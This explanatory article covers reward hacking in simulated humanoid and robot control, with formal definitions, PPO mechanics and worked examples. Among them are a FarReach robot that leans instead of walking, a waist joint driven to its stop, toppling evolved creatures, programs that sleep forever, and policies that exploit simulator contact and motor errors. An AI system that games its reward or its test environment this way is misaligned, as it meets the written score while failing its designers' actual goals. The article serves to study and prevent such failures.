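# Reward hacking in simulated humanoid and robot control, and how motion is regularised against it

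## How a simulated robot learns, and what counts as reward hacking

Reward hacking is a failure of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to earn a higher numerical score, called the reward. A system hacks its reward when it scores well on the reward as written but doesn't do what the designer wanted. In robotics, this usually shows up in how the robot moves. A humanoid leans far over to put its hand on a target, flails its free arm, or runs its motors close to their limits, and earns at least as much reward as a robot that walks over and reaches.

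Most of this training happens in simulators, where falls do no damage and thousands of robots can practise at once. The movement still has to work on a machine with real motors, so engineers restrain it by adding penalties to the reward, imposing limits, or keeping the robot's movements close to recordings of human motion. A regulariser is any added term, constraint or structure that restrains how the robot moves, whatever the task. Its effect depends on where it acts in the training loop.

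### One control step

*Beyond Reward Hacking* (Bora, 2026) describes training a simulated humanoid, 1.91 m tall and weighing 69 kg, on a laptop graphics card. Fifty times a second, the simulator assembles an observation containing the velocity of the robot's base, the direction of gravity relative to its body, the commanded movement, the state of the joints, the previous action, and a scan of the terrain along 187 rays. The policy, a neural network with three hidden layers of 128 units each, turns this observation into an action $a$ with one entry for each of 11 joints in the legs and waist.

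The action is not a force. It shifts each joint's target angle away from a default pose $q_0$:

$$q^* = q_0 + 0.5\,a$$

A proportional-derivative (PD) controller then converts the target into a motor torque. In its textbook form it computes

$$\tau = k_p\,(q^* - q) - k_d\,\dot q$$

where $q$ is the joint's actual angle, $\dot q$ its speed, and $k_p$ and $k_d$ are fixed gains. The joint behaves like a spring with a damper, pulled towards $q^*$. The physics engine applies the torques, works out the contacts with the ground and advances the body by a two-hundredth of a second, four times over, before the policy acts again. The reward function then maps the result to a single number.

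A policy can set the target angle well past the joint's range just to stretch the virtual spring and get more torque. Using that torque carries no penalty unless the designer adds one.

### Return, episodes and PPO

An episode is one run of the simulation from a reset to an end. Training adjusts the policy to maximise the expected return, the discounted sum of rewards over the episode:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big]$$

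The discount factor $\gamma$ is just below 1. With Bora's value of 0.99 and 50 steps per second, a reward two seconds away counts about 37% as much as an immediate one.

Episodes end at a time limit, or earlier if the robot falls. If the reward at every step is positive, early termination acts as a penalty without being a term in the reward function, because the robot loses the rewards from the remaining steps. If the average reward per step is negative, the robot can increase its return by falling over immediately.

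Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is the most common algorithm for the adjusting. The policy outputs a probability distribution over actions, so the robot tries slightly different movements from similar states. A second network, the critic, estimates the return to expect from each state. PPO combines these estimates with the rewards that followed into an advantage $A$ for each action, which measures how much better the action turned out than the critic's estimate. It then maximises

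$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\big)\big]$$

where $\rho$ is the action's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, as in Bora's runs, a good action brings no further gain once its probability has grown by a fifth. The clipping keeps one lucky batch from overturning the policy.

Bora runs 2,048 copies of the robot in parallel for 24 steps each between updates. Over the project's 13,500 updates, that is roughly 660 million control steps, or five months of robot time. PPO compares actions only by the rewards that followed them, and a search this large can find quite small differences in score, whatever movement produces them.

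### A reward with one term

Kuang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *SkillBlender*, introduce a training method of that name together with SkillBench, a set of simulated humanoid tasks. One task, FarReach, has the robot bring both hands to two distant points. On the Unitree H1, a commercial humanoid about 1.7 m tall with 19 joints, the entire reward is

$$R(s,a) = 5\,e^{-4\,\lVert p_{wr} - \hat p_{wr}\rVert}$$

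where $p_{wr}$ stands for the positions of the wrists and $\hat p_{wr}$ for their targets. A step with the wrists exactly on target pays 5 points. At 5 cm, the threshold for success, a step pays 4.1. At half a metre it pays 0.7, and at a metre less than 0.1.

The formula has no term for trunk angle, foot placement, torque or power. Two robots with their wrists at the same points earn the same reward, even if one stands upright and the other bends sideways at the hips. Balance affects the reward only indirectly, because a robot on the floor will struggle to hold its wrists on distant targets.

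The reward still favours some postures over others. Each step with the wrists on target earns close to five points and each step spent walking there earns much less, so a lunge that arrives sooner earns more. Bora makes the general point that if the reward has no term for a joint, the joint's angle depends on its incidental effect on the rest of the score. If moving the joint in one direction keeps raising the score across its whole range, the best angle is at the mechanical stop. The waist of Bora's humanoid went to its stop after the waist penalty was removed.

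Kuang and colleagues trained the H1 on FarReach with plain PPO, using 4,096 parallel simulations. Over 20 test runs, the robot finished 1.6 cm from the targets on average, with a mean trunk tilt of 0.242 radians (14 degrees) and a mean joint torque of 23.4 newton-metres. Their own method uses the same reward but can only blend the outputs of pretrained skills. With that method, the robot finished 2.1 cm away, with a tilt of less than 3 degrees and a torque of 13.5 newton-metres. Kuang and colleagues call plain PPO's behaviour on the easy tasks severe reward hacking, though whether it counts as reward hacking depends on the definition.

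### Two formal definitions

The true reward $R$ would fully capture what the designer wants. Nobody has $R$ written down, so designers use a computable proxy reward $\tilde R$ in its place. $J(\pi, R)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ under $R$.

The first formal definition came from Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. A proxy and a true reward are hackable, relative to a set of policies and an environment, if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

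$$J(\pi,\tilde R) < J(\pi',\tilde R) \quad\text{and}\quad J(\pi,R) > J(\pi',R)$$

Moving from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ then raises the proxy score but lowers the true reward. Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point of true reward. Suppose the proxy rewards only the attic. Cleaning just the attic scores 1 on both the proxy and the true reward, while cleaning the other two rooms scores 0 on the proxy and 2 on the true reward, so the pair of reward functions is hackable. If the proxy rewards both the attic and the bedroom, no such reversal exists, so leaving out the kitchen does not make the pair hackable.

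That safety disappears once policies may act at random, as PPO's do. For example, one robot might clean the attic 60% of the time and nothing else, while another cleans the attic 50% of the time and the kitchen always. A proxy that counts only the attic scores them 0.6 and 0.5, but the true reward, which counts both rooms, scores them 0.6 and 1.5. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over all stochastic policies, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant. This is because expected return is linear in how often a policy visits each state and action. If two linear functions do not point in the same direction, there is always some direction in which one rises while the other falls, and stochastic policies can shift their visit frequencies that way.

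The proof covers only environments with finitely many states and actions. A humanoid simulator is not such an environment, but the lesson carries over. If the designer of FarReach cares about posture or effort, the FarReach reward is hackable, as is nearly every reward anyone has written for a robot. The definition classifies pairs of rewards, so it cannot establish whether a particular policy is hacking, and Skalse and colleagues point out that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking. They also concede that the definition is arguably too strict, partly because it is symmetric. A policy with a low proxy score and very good true results also makes a pair hackable, although training on the proxy would be unlikely to find that policy.

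Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, start from two gaps in the informal idea. Optimising $-R$ would certainly make the true reward fall, but nobody would call $-R$ a proxy in the first place, so a definition has to say what a reasonable proxy is. It also needs a threshold, since merely mediocre results do not look like hacking. They meet both needs with a base policy $\pi_{\text{base}}$, some ordinary way of behaving that the designer could have had in mind. A proxy counts as reasonable if it correlates with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits:

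$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu_{\pi_{\text{base}}}}\!\left[\frac{\tilde R(s,a)-J(\pi_{\text{base}},\tilde R)}{\sigma_{\tilde R}}\cdot\frac{R(s,a)-J(\pi_{\text{base}},R)}{\sigma_R}\right] = r > 0$$

Here $\mu_{\pi_{\text{base}}}$ is the distribution of those states and actions, the $\sigma$ terms are the standard deviations of the two rewards over it, and $J$ is scaled so that it equals the average reward. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy does worse than the base policy on the true reward:

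$$J(\pi,R) < J(\pi_{\text{base}},R)$$

One of their test cases is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars influence the flow. Average speed is a sensible proxy for short commutes as long as all the cars drive roughly as people do. When the self-driving cars were optimised hard for average speed, they blocked the on-ramps so that traffic already on the highway could move freely. The true reward fell from about −2,300 under the base policy to about −57,000.

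To apply this to FarReach, we can take the upright SkillBlender controller as the base policy. The correlation is plausible because a robot that walks over and reaches has done more of the job when its wrists are closer to the target. The reported errors describe final states and the tilts are averages over whole runs, so they allow only a rough calculation. Plain PPO gains about 0.09 points a step from its extra accuracy but tilts 0.197 radians more. If the designer's true reward is the wrist reward minus $c$ points per radian of tilt, plain PPO falls below the base policy once $c$ exceeds about 0.47, so it is a hack unless the designer is nearly indifferent to leaning.

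Whether the leaning policy counts as a hack depends on the base policy. Compared with a robot that stands upright with its wrists half a metre short of the targets, the leaning policy becomes a hack only when the penalty for tilt reaches about 17 points per radian. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) sets the line between beneficial and detrimental results lower still, at what would happen if nobody deployed the agent. By that standard, a robot that leans but reaches the targets is beneficial if it breaks nothing.

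The correlation-based definition is closer to how roboticists use the term, because it involves comparing behaviour with a usable alternative. The drawback is that someone has to specify both the alternative and the true reward. Kuang and colleagues do not formally define either. They rely on tilt, torque and similar measurements, along with pictures of the motion, which is a reasonable substitute but does not specify how much each measurement should count.

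### Loopholes, simulator flaws and poor training

A leaning robot on FarReach exploits a loophole in the reward. The physics may be accurate, and a real H1 in the same pose would earn the same points. The remedy is to change the reward or restrict the motion.

A flaw in the simulator is a different problem from a flaw in the reward. If the contact model lets a foot gain energy from the floor, a policy can learn a gait that depends on that error, and the gait will fail on hardware however well the reward is designed. The formal definitions do not detect this by themselves because they evaluate the true reward and the proxy in the same environment, so a glitch that raises both in the simulator counts as success. The direct remedy is more accurate physics, and running the policy in a second simulator is an easy test.

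Papers define reward hacking differently. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 anecdotes from researchers, separates systems that game the training signal from systems that break the intended constraints of their environment. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) counts the exploitation of environment bugs as one of six categories of reward hacking. Some cases could be classed as a flaw in either the reward or the simulator. If a simulated motor delivers more torque than the real one can, an engineer may blame the missing motor limit or the missing effort penalty, and adding either might be enough.

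Poor training is easier to distinguish from reward hacking, because the policy scores lower than it would by completing the task. In SkillBench's BoxTransfer task, the robot moves a box from one table to another. The reward gives up to 5 points for the box being at its target and up to 1 for the wrists being near the box. Plain PPO left the box 43 cm from the target on average, against a success threshold of 5 cm. Completing the task would have scored higher, so this policy was not exploiting a loophole. On long tasks like this one, Kuang and colleagues occasionally saw robots stop exploring after earning a fairly high intermediate reward. More or better training could help in such cases, but it can make matters worse when the reward is hackable. Skalse and colleagues describe cases in which the true reward rises with the proxy for a while, then collapses as the proxy keeps rising.

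The relevant comparison is between the proxy scores of the unwanted and intended behaviours. The unwanted behaviour need not have the highest possible score, because PPO improves a policy step by step and may settle on a mediocre exploit long before it finds one that scores much higher.

### Why odd-looking motion may be fine

In SkillBench, the H1 robot's torso only turns about the vertical axis, and its ankles pitch but do not roll. A person reaching low and to one side bends the spine and rolls the ankles. The H1 can do neither, so even a good solution will look stiff or lopsided, and a rule that penalised every departure from human posture would exclude some movements the task requires.

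Strange behaviour is weak evidence of reward hacking in other fields too. Dharna and colleagues describe Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move broke a convention that players learn as children, and some onlookers suspected that the operator had made a mistake. AlphaGo won that game. It was rewarded for winning, which was what its designers wanted, so there was no difference between the reward and their goal to exploit.

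High effort can be misleading in the same way. SkillBench's FootballShoot task requires the robot to kick a ball to within 1.5 m of a goal position. Kuang and colleagues compared six methods on the H1, and only SkillBlender met that target on average. It also used the most joint power, 92.8 watts. A method that switches between skills one at a time used 22.6 watts and stayed almost perfectly upright, but it left the ball 1.8 m away.

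## How movement exploits a reward or a simulator

Odd movement is an exploit only if a flaw in the reward or the simulator causes it to be rewarded. The reward may leave out a quantity, or barely change near its target. The episode may end before a movement's consequences arrive, or the rules about falling may favour doing nothing. The simulated physics may also be wrong. An engineer can check for each of these flaws, often with a few lines of algebra.

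Several of the measurements below come from Bora's humanoid project. Bora worked alone, without an institution or outside funding, and trained one simulated robot with one random seed. The robot's masses were calculated as if its parts were solid, and its simulated torque limits are not those of the motors intended for the real machine. The results are therefore good evidence that an exploit can happen, but they are too limited to estimate reliably how often it does.

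### A joint missing from the reward

A joint whose angle $q$ has no term in the reward can drift to its mechanical stop, $q_{\max}$, because the angle still has an incidental effect $g(q)$ on the return, through balance or the timing of steps. Given enough training, even a tiny slope in $g$ takes the joint to the stop, because nothing in the reward opposes the drift.

A quadratic penalty $-\mu(q-q_0)^2$ does push back, and it pushes harder the further the joint moves from its neutral angle $q_0$. At the stop, the slope of the total is

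$$g'(q_{\max}) - 2\mu\,(q_{\max}-q_0)$$

If this is negative, the robot earns more reward by backing away from the stop. For a stop 45 degrees (0.785 radians) from neutral, that requires $\mu$ to exceed about 0.64 times the slope of $g$. With a constant slope, the joint settles at $q_0 + g'/(2\mu)$, so the penalty shrinks the offset without removing it. Holding the joint within 5 degrees of neutral requires nine times the value of $\mu$ needed to move it off the stop.

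Bora removed the waist penalty when training a humanoid on rough terrain. The penalty came from a configuration for a different robot, which turns by rotating its hips, whereas Bora's humanoid has no joint for that and turns at the waist. Without the penalty, the waist stayed at +45.00 degrees on every step. The problem did not show in the logs, because the policy scored better than the corrected one. Its reward was 27.4, compared with 25.7, and the robot fell in 2.8% of episodes, compared with 5.3%.

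The two policies' rewards are only roughly comparable, because correcting the policy meant changing the reward function, and with a single seed the difference in falls could be luck. Still, anyone choosing between the policies from the training logs would have picked the twisted one. Under that policy the robot cannot turn any further to one side, and on hardware its waist would press constantly against a metal stop.

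Bora eventually fixed this by commanding the waist instead of penalising it. The policy receives a target angle $q^*$ between −0.7 and 0.7 radians, set to zero half the time, and earns a reward of $\exp(-(q-q^*)^2/0.2^2)$, where $q$ is the measured waist angle. The reward therefore covers the joint without preventing it from turning. The average waist error was below 4 degrees at the end of each of the project's four training stages.

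### A reward that is flat near its target

The waist reward is a Gaussian kernel, a bell-shaped function that equals 1 on target and falls on either side. Designers like it because it is smooth and bounded. Its weakness is that the top of the bell is flat, so small errors barely reduce the reward.

Take a robot with a command to stand still, and let $v \ge 0$ be the speed at which it drifts. The kernel pays $\exp(-v^2/\sigma^2)$. Let $g(v)$ collect every other effect of drifting on the return. For example, stepping slightly forward may be easier to balance than standing. The total is

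$$f(v) = e^{-v^2/\sigma^2} + g(v), \qquad f'(v) = -\frac{2v}{\sigma^2}\,e^{-v^2/\sigma^2} + g'(v)$$

The kernel has zero slope at $v=0$, so $f'(0)=g'(0)$. If $g'(0)$ is even slightly positive, $f$ rises as the robot starts to move, so standing still is not optimal. Near zero the kernel falls by only about $v^2/\sigma^2$, and any incentive proportional to $v$ exceeds a penalty proportional to $v^2$ when $v$ is small enough.

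The resulting drift can be substantial. With $\sigma = 0.5$ m/s, the value Bora used, a robot drifting at 0.2 m/s covers 12 metres a minute and still collects $e^{-0.16} = 0.85$ of the full reward. An incidental gain of about 1.4 points per m/s is enough to hold the drift at that speed. The kernel falls most steeply at around 0.35 m/s, where it drops by 1.7 points per m/s. If a steady incentive exceeds that rate, drifting faster always gains more reward than the kernel takes away.

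The fix is a penalty proportional to speed, $-\lambda|v|$. Just above zero speed, the slope of the reward becomes $g'(0)-\lambda$, so standing still is a local optimum whenever $g'(0)<\lambda$. Bora used $\lambda = 1.5$, which subtracts 0.3 points at 0.2 m/s, twice as much as the kernel does. Before the change, the robot crept forward on every zero command. Afterwards it drifted at 0.01 to 0.04 m/s. The penalty applies only when the command is zero, because otherwise it would penalise the robot for walking as instructed.

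SkillBench's FarReach reward does not have this flaw. Its exponent, $-4d$, is linear in the wrists' distance $d$ from their targets, so the first centimetre of error lowers the reward by 0.2 points. A Gaussian with the same value at half a metre, $5e^{-8d^2}$, would lower it by only 0.004 points. Sharpening the wrist term further would not fix the leaning, which comes from missing terms.

### An episode that ends too soon

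The return counts nothing that happens after the episode. A movement that ends in a heap is fine if the heap comes late enough.

The best-known case predates modern reinforcement learning for robots: in 1994, Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of connected blocks by keeping and varying the highest scorers. The score, called fitness, corresponds to the return in reinforcement learning. Sims used each creature's average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. He hoped for limbs or snake-like motion but got tall, rigid creatures that fell over, some of which added a somersault to travel further. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) includes this case in a collection of anecdotes from researchers who evolve programs and virtual creatures.

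A rough calculation explains why. When a pole of height $h$ topples, its centre moves about $h/2$ sideways, once. A creature that shuffles along at speed $u$ covers $uT$ in a trial of length $T$. Falling therefore wins when

$$T < \frac{h}{2u}$$

If a simulated creature is scored on how far its centre of mass travels, a tall body can score well by falling over. A 5-metre pole that topples moves its centre of mass 2.5 metres, which is farther than a creature shuffling at 0.2 m/s travels in any trial shorter than 12.5 seconds. In a one-minute trial, the pole would have to be 24 metres tall to match the shuffle. Sims let each creature settle before scoring began, so that the energy stored in its starting pose no longer counted.

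Peter Krcah had similar trouble when he bred creatures to jump. He first scored the highest point their centre of gravity reached, which sometimes produced static towers. He switched to the height reached by whichever block had started lowest, and some scores rose nearly tenfold. Lehman and colleagues describe the winners as a heavy head on a long thin pole. They kicked their foot off the ground and toppled head first, swinging the foot high into the air. The score recorded only the highest point of the trial, so the landing didn't affect it.

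Making the episode longer helps less than one might expect, because the discount factor also shortens the future. Consider a robot on the FarReach reward that lunges, reaches its targets after half a second and collapses two seconds later. Another robot walks over, arrives after 1.5 seconds and stays there indefinitely. Ignore what either earns on the way or after a fall. At 50 steps per second with $\gamma = 0.99$, the discounted returns are

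$$5\cdot\frac{\gamma^{25}-\gamma^{125}}{1-\gamma}\approx 247 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 5\cdot\frac{\gamma^{75}}{1-\gamma}\approx 235$$

The lunge earns the higher discounted return, even though the walker's episode never ends. Without discounting, the walker would earn more in any episode longer than 3.5 seconds. Training code can also correct for an artificial time limit by adding the critic's estimate of the remaining return, which removes the incentive to sacrifice balance in the last few steps. That correction is only as accurate as the critic, and it doesn't change the horizon set by $\gamma$. Model predictive control (MPC), which plans a short way ahead at every step instead of using a trained policy, has the same weakness for consequences that fall beyond the end of its plan.

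### Survival bonuses and the end of an episode

Designers often give a robot a fixed bonus for each step it stays upright and end the episode when it falls. Under these two rules, the optimal behaviour can be to stand still or to fall over at once.

Let $b$ be the bonus per step and $w$ the extra reward per step for walking, after subtracting the cost of the effort. Suppose that standing never leads to a fall, and that each step of the control loop spent walking ends in a fall with probability $p$. The expected returns are

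$$V_{\text{stand}} = \frac{b}{1-\gamma}, \qquad V_{\text{walk}} = \frac{b+w}{1-\gamma(1-p)}$$

Standing still is better when

$$\frac{b}{w} > \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma\,p}$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$ and 50 steps per second, a robot that falls after an average of two seconds of walking has $p = 0.01$, and it earns more by standing still once the bonus is 1% larger than the walking reward. If it falls every twenty seconds, the bonus has to be ten times the walking reward before standing still earns more. A bonus that is harmless once a robot walks well can therefore stop it from practising early in training, when it falls often.

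When the average reward per step is negative, the size of the fall penalty decides whether falling at once pays. If the average is $-c$, carrying on forever returns $-c/(1-\gamma)$. A robot that falls after $n$ steps and then pays a penalty $F$ gets

$$-c\,\frac{1-\gamma^n}{1-\gamma} - \gamma^n F$$

Comparing the two, falling is better whenever

$$F < \frac{c}{1-\gamma}$$

The number of steps $n$ cancels out, so the duration of the fall doesn't matter. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a net loss of 0.1 points per step, the fall penalty must exceed 10 points. The danger is greatest early in training, when the robot is penalised for torque and jerky actions but rarely earns the task reward.

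Raising the survival bonus above the ongoing penalties removes the incentive to fall but strengthens the incentive to stand still. If a policy early in training falls every two seconds, with ongoing penalties of 0.1 and a walking reward of 1, the bonus must be between 0.1 and about 1. If it falls every second, the upper limit drops to about 0.5. A designer can start with a low bonus or easy terrain, which widens the range, or make the walking reward so large that the bonus hardly matters.

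Doing nothing has earned high scores outside robotics too. Lehman and colleagues describe GenProg, which repairs software by digital evolution. Its fitness function capped the processor time a program could use, and some evolved programs slept forever, which used none. Bora's humanoid similarly kept both feet on the ground in a leg-lifting task with a large penalty for falling, though the movement it was supposed to copy was also impossible to balance.

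### Errors in the simulated physics

A simulator advances the world in small time steps, and a step can create energy. The simplest scheme, Euler's method, holds speed and force constant during each step $h$. Its explicit form multiplies the energy of an oscillation at angular frequency $\omega$ by $1+h^2\omega^2$ at every step. With a step of five milliseconds, an oscillation of one cycle per second gains about 20% in energy each second. At ten cycles per second, it gains about 10% at every step, so the motion becomes enormous almost immediately.

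Sims's simulator used a simple Euler method, which was adequate for ordinary motion, but swimming creatures that twitched small body parts very fast gained energy from its errors and shot through the water at unrealistic speeds. Lehman and colleagues report a separate bug in his collision code that threw a creature into the air when it knocked the corners of two of its own body parts together in a certain way. Current engines mostly use integration schemes that avoid runaway energy growth, but they still make other kinds of errors.

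Contact with the ground is a persistent source of error. Many engines let bodies sink into each other slightly, then push them apart with a force that grows with the depth. If a body moves quickly or the time step is long, it can end up deep in the floor before the engine detects the collision, and the push then returns more energy than the body had. Cheney and co-workers met this problem while evolving soft robots, a case Lehman and colleagues also describe. To save computing time, the simulator used longer time steps for robots with fewer cells. Evolution produced robots with only a few cells, which sank into the ground between steps and vibrated across the floor as the engine pushed them back out. Cheney's team added damping, raised the minimum robot size and changed the rule for choosing the time step.

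Today's humanoid simulators are far more careful, but their contact forces are still sensitive to small changes in the robot's position. In *Contact-UAN*, Fey, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) measured this sensitivity in a MuJoCo physics engine model of the Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints. Raising the robot by 2 millimetres cut the force between foot and ground by roughly half, and tilting it by 2 degrees changed the supporting moment by about 45%. For comparison, a foot coming down at 1 m/s travels 5 millimetres in one five-millisecond physics step of Bora's simulator.

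Motors are the other weak point. An idealised motor delivers its full torque $\tau_{\max}$ at any speed, but a real one loses torque as it spins faster. Fey, Margolis and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap for Athletic Loco-Manipulation*, used a standard approximation. When a joint turns at speed $\dot q$ in the direction of the torque, with $\dot q_{\max}$ its top speed,

$$\tau \le \tau_{\max}\left(1-\frac{\dot q}{\dot q_{\max}}\right)$$

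If a motor's driving torque falls linearly from $\tau_{\max}$ at rest to zero at top speed, its mechanical power $\tau\dot q$ peaks at half the top speed, where it equals $\tau_{\max}\dot q_{\max}/4$. The motor keeps its full torque for braking. An idealised motor, which has full driving torque at every speed, delivers four times that peak power at top speed. If the simulator uses the idealised motor, a policy that has to throw a ball as far as possible will use the extra power.

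Fey and colleagues used a four-legged Unitree B2 robot with an arm on its back. Simple formulas describe the friction and lag in the arm's gearboxes badly, so the team trained a small neural network to add corrective torques to the simulated arm until its movements matched recordings of the real one. They call the network an unsupervised actuator net (UAN). They also capped the arm's total power, because the real arm entered a protective state when it drew too much.

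One experiment compared motor models by training throwing policies for the arm alone, on a fixed base, in six versions of the simulator. On hardware, the policy from the unmodified simulator strayed so far from a sensible motion that it failed to throw the ball. Policies from two other versions, which randomised the motor properties during training, also behaved unstably. The policy trained with the UAN threw furthest and had the smallest gap between simulated and real distance. The full robot later threw a 100-gram ball about 20 metres, slightly further than in simulation.

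During development, two of the arm's links failed structurally and another began to deform. The simulator treated the links as rigid and unbreakable, which meant a violent swing could not damage them in simulation. Correcting the motors had not addressed this weakness, so Fey and colleagues reinforced the arm with supports and aluminium tube.

In 2026 experiments on the G1, a humanoid, Fey and colleagues trained a UAN on 6.5 minutes of recorded walking, then trained policies with and without it. For jumping, they first trained each policy to copy a reference motion (a designed or recorded movement), then fine-tuned it to jump higher. Before fine-tuning, both policies worked on the real robot. After fine-tuning, the policy trained in the uncorrected simulator, without the UAN, failed on landing, while the one trained with the UAN jumped higher and landed stably, even when pushed.

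Fey and colleagues are rightly cautious in writing that the failure is "consistent with" a policy exploiting errors in the motor model. The failure appeared only after optimisation for height, which suggests exploitation. But higher jumps also land harder, and a motor model accurate enough for a small jump may be too inaccurate for a large one. The baseline policies had also trained with additional randomisation of the robot's properties, so the UAN was not the only difference between the two groups.

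The running results suggest a milder problem than a hack. At commanded speeds of up to 2.5 m/s, both policies ran about equally fast, but the one trained with the UAN used about 20% less torque than the baseline. At 3 m/s, the baseline triggered the motors' overheating protection after a few seconds. Its movement looked right, but its forces were wrong, and neither a video nor a speed measurement would have revealed this. The corrected simulator is also incomplete because it does not model motor temperature.

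### Why optimising in a simulator overstates the result

Even a simulator with no systematic error produces overoptimistic scores once a policy has been optimised in it. Suppose two gaits each earn exactly 100 on the real robot, and the simulator's score for each is independently and equally likely to be 10 too high or 10 too low, so its average error is zero. If the gait with the higher simulated score is chosen, that score averages 105, because at least one of the two gaits scores 110 three times out of four. The chosen gait still earns 100 on the robot. With ten gaits, the highest simulated score is almost always 110.

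Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, call this gap the simulation optimisation bias. Let $\xi$ stand for the physical parameters of a simulator, such as masses, friction and delays, and let $J(\theta,\xi)$ be the expected return of a policy with parameters $\theta$ in that simulator. Training uses the average over $n$ sampled simulators:

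$$\hat J_n(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J(\theta,\xi_i)$$

The bias is the expected score of the policy that looks best on the sample, minus the score of the policy that is best over the whole distribution:

$$b = \mathbb{E}_\xi\Big[\max_\theta \hat J_n(\theta)\Big] - \max_\theta \mathbb{E}_\xi\big[J(\theta,\xi)\big] \ge 0$$

Let $\theta^*$ be the policy with the highest true score. On any sample, the maximum of $\hat J_n$ is at least $\hat J_n(\theta^*)$, whose expected value is the true score of $\theta^*$. The expected maximum is therefore at least the true optimum. The bias is zero only if $\theta^*$ also maximises $\hat J_n$ in essentially every sample.

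The bias shrinks as the number of sampled simulators, $n$, grows. In the two-gait example, averaging two independent simulators lowers it from 5 points to 3.75. In an example from Muratore and colleagues, someone sits in a catapult on either Mars or Venus, without knowing which, and adjusts the spring to keep the shot as low as possible. With 30 sampled planets, the bias was still about 0.9 metres of height.

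Domain randomisation trains a policy on many simulators with different physical parameters. One argument for it is that a movement that relies on one exact friction value will fail in most of them. Muratore and colleagues also used this idea to decide when to stop training. They train a candidate policy on one set of simulators, then refine copies of it on fresh sets. If the copies do much better than the candidate on the fresh sets, the candidate depends too much on the set it trained on, and training continues with more simulators. In simulated tests on a ball-balancing plate and a pole on a cart, the resulting policies tolerated changes in friction and delay better than plain PPO policies trained on a single model.

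The theory assumes that the real robot behaves like another draw from the distribution of simulators. Randomising friction does nothing about an effect that every sampled simulator leaves out, such as links that can break. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021) proves that if the class of simulators is finite or varies smoothly enough, the policy's loss in the real environment, compared with the best possible policy, grows more slowly than the length of the episode. For a humanoid, though, it is hard to know whether the class includes anything close to the real machine.

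Wide randomisation also tends to make a policy move as if its motors were weak, because the policy must work with both weak and strong motors. Fey and colleagues give this as a reason to correct the motor model instead, and their G1 policies trained with the UAN used no randomisation of the robot's own properties.

### Reward hacking or model error

Researchers disagree about what to call an exploit of the simulator. In the throwing study, Fey and colleagues describe reward hacking as a policy exploiting imperfections in the simulation, and add that an underspecified reward makes it worse. Muratore and colleagues (2019) describe the same behaviour as over-fitting to a faulty model. The review *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (Muratore, Ramos and colleagues, 2021) does too, and traces the faults to omitted physics, badly estimated parameters and the simulator's discrete time steps.

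In the jumping experiment, the copying policies transferred from the same flawed simulator in which the height reward led to a failed landing, so the choice of reward mattered. A reward for following a reference keeps the robot near movements that the simulator gets roughly right, while a reward for height lets it search beyond them. The simulator also mattered, because Fey and colleagues fixed the landing by changing the motor model without changing the height reward. In contrast, more accurate physics would not have straightened Bora's waist or kept Sims's creatures from toppling.

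The broad use of the term includes failures in which the policy exploits nothing. Muratore and colleagues note in their review that simulators often underestimate friction, so a policy's commands are too weak to get the real robot moving. Such a policy scores well in simulation and fails at its intended task, but the same policy written by hand would fail in the same way. If this counted as reward hacking, so would every mismatch between simulator and hardware.

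A more useful test is whether optimisation made the problem worse. If a policy's simulated score keeps rising during training while its score on hardware falls, the policy is exploiting the simulator's errors. The review describes a related measure from Kadian and co-workers, the correlation between simulated and real performance across a set of runs. A value near 1 means that improvements in the simulator carry over to the robot, and a value near 0 suggests exploitation. Calculating the correlation requires repeated trials on the real robot, which training in simulation was supposed to avoid.

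An engineer can often locate the fault in a misbehaving policy by keeping the reward fixed and changing the physics, and usually doesn't need to label the misbehaviour. For the G1, both going back to the reference motion and correcting the motors worked, but only correcting the motors kept the extra height.

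## Measuring accuracy and feasibility

An engineer can't tell from the return that a policy is exploiting it, because a successful exploit raises it. In the training logs, the humanoid with the twisted waist looked like an improvement. The return also combines things the engineer would want to measure separately. Suppose a FarReach episode lasts 500 steps and we ignore discounting. One robot keeps its wrists 5 cm off target throughout, while another earns nothing for 90 steps and then holds its wrists exactly on target. Both collect about 2,050 points, and neither total contains any information about posture.

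Benchmark designers therefore report accuracy metrics, which measure how close the final state is to the goal, and feasibility metrics, which measure whether the motion is stable and moderate enough for a real robot. Neither kind is much use alone, because the leaning FarReach robot scores better than the upright one on accuracy, and a robot that just stands still scores better than both on feasibility.

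### The five measures in SkillBench

SkillBench has one accuracy metric and four feasibility metrics, which Kuang and colleagues define in words. For a run of $T$ steps on a robot with $N$ joints, a natural way to write them is

$$\text{Error} = \lVert x_T - \hat x\rVert_1 \ \text{(m)}, \qquad \text{Tilt} = \frac{1}{2T}\sum_t \big(|\phi_t| + |\theta_t|\big) \ \text{(rad)}, \qquad h = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t z_t \ \text{(m)}$$

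$$\bar\tau = \frac{1}{NT}\sum_{t,j} |\tau_{j,t}| \ \text{(N·m)}, \qquad \bar P = \frac{1}{NT}\sum_{t,j} |\tau_{j,t}\,\dot q_{j,t}| \ \text{(W)}$$

Here $x_T$ is the final position of the wrists or the object, $\hat x$ is its target, $\phi$ and $\theta$ are the roll and pitch of the robot's root (its pelvis), and $z$ is the root's height. The benchmark averages each feasibility metric over a run and then over 20 runs. A higher root counts as better, as do lower values of all the other metrics.

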